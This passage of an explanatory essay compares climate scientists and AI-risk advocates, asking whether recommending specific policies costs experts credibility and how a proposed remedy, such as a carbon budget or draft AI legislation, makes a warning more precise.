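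A report without recommendations can still prompt a politician to at least make a public statement. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the AI report at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. García Martínez quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

The rule against recommendations doesn't prevent every distortion. Writers still choose which dangers to cover and at what length, and a large group that has to agree may settle on the less alarming wording. Brysse and colleagues suspected that groups writing assessments lean towards less dramatic claims more than scientists working alone do. Lawmakers who want a remedy also have to get one from somebody else, who may be less careful about the evidence.

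### What advocacy costs a scientist

Scientists often avoid recommending policies because they expect to lose credibility, and several experiments have tested whether they do. In 2017 John Kotcher and four colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. No statement changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

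Recommending a policy therefore seems to carry less risk than scientists fear, but the particular policy matters. It is unclear why nuclear power did worse, though it was controversial and readers may not have expected a climate scientist to support it. The experiment also tested only one scientist and one short message, and asked readers for their opinion straight away.

Other recommendations have damaged trust more widely. In the experiment by Palm and colleagues, advice to change one's own behaviour lowered trust in climate scientists. In a larger 2023 experiment, Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less. Proposing an AI safety test is probably more like the climate scientist's call for limits on power plants, but backing a bill with sponsors from only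 one party may be more like Nature's endorsement.

These experiments measured the public's reactions, while advocates mostly worry about what officials think. Orpheus found that staffers took visitors with a draft bill more seriously, so a specific remedy may add to credibility in Congress. The governance worker's second-hand story was about someone who lost standing by talking about existential risk, not by proposing a policy. If both accounts are typical, advocates in Washington have more reason to play down the danger than to hide the remedy.

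### When a remedy makes the warning more precise

Proposing a remedy can also force an expert to state the danger more exactly. An expert can warn that AI could be catastrophic without committing to much, but one who drafts a law has to say which systems it covers, what would trigger it and how much harm would justify its cost. Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act, for example, was precise enough for critics to see that it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach.

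Climate advisers were caught overselling in much the same way. A limit of 1,000 billion tonnes is both a warning and a remedy, since it sets the point at which the danger becomes unacceptable and the amount people may still emit. Anderson could show that the hopeful scenarios relied on carbon removal only because there was a total to subtract emissions from. Orpheus now gives similar advice on AI and wants advocates to combine clear explanations of specific threats with concrete proposals, such as draft legislation.

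A precise number can also cause trouble when it changes. The University of Hamburg's *CGG visiting researcher Dr. Oliver Geden publishes commentary in Nature Geoscience* (2018) recounts that a recalculation unexpectedly and significantly enlarged the carbon budget for ambitious targets. Geden argued that climate scientists misunderstand how much such budgets matter to policymakers. A correction like this may be honest, but a government that missed the old limit could easily take it as permission to wait. AI experts who define the point of danger by a threshold of computing power will probably have to revise it too, as developers learn to build stronger systems with less.

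Experts can propose some remedies while saying hardly anything about the danger. The March 2023 letter described the pause exactly but did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. Amodei's plan would require a fuller account of the danger, because whoever drafts the power to block training runs will have to describe what evidence would show a run is too dangerous to continue.
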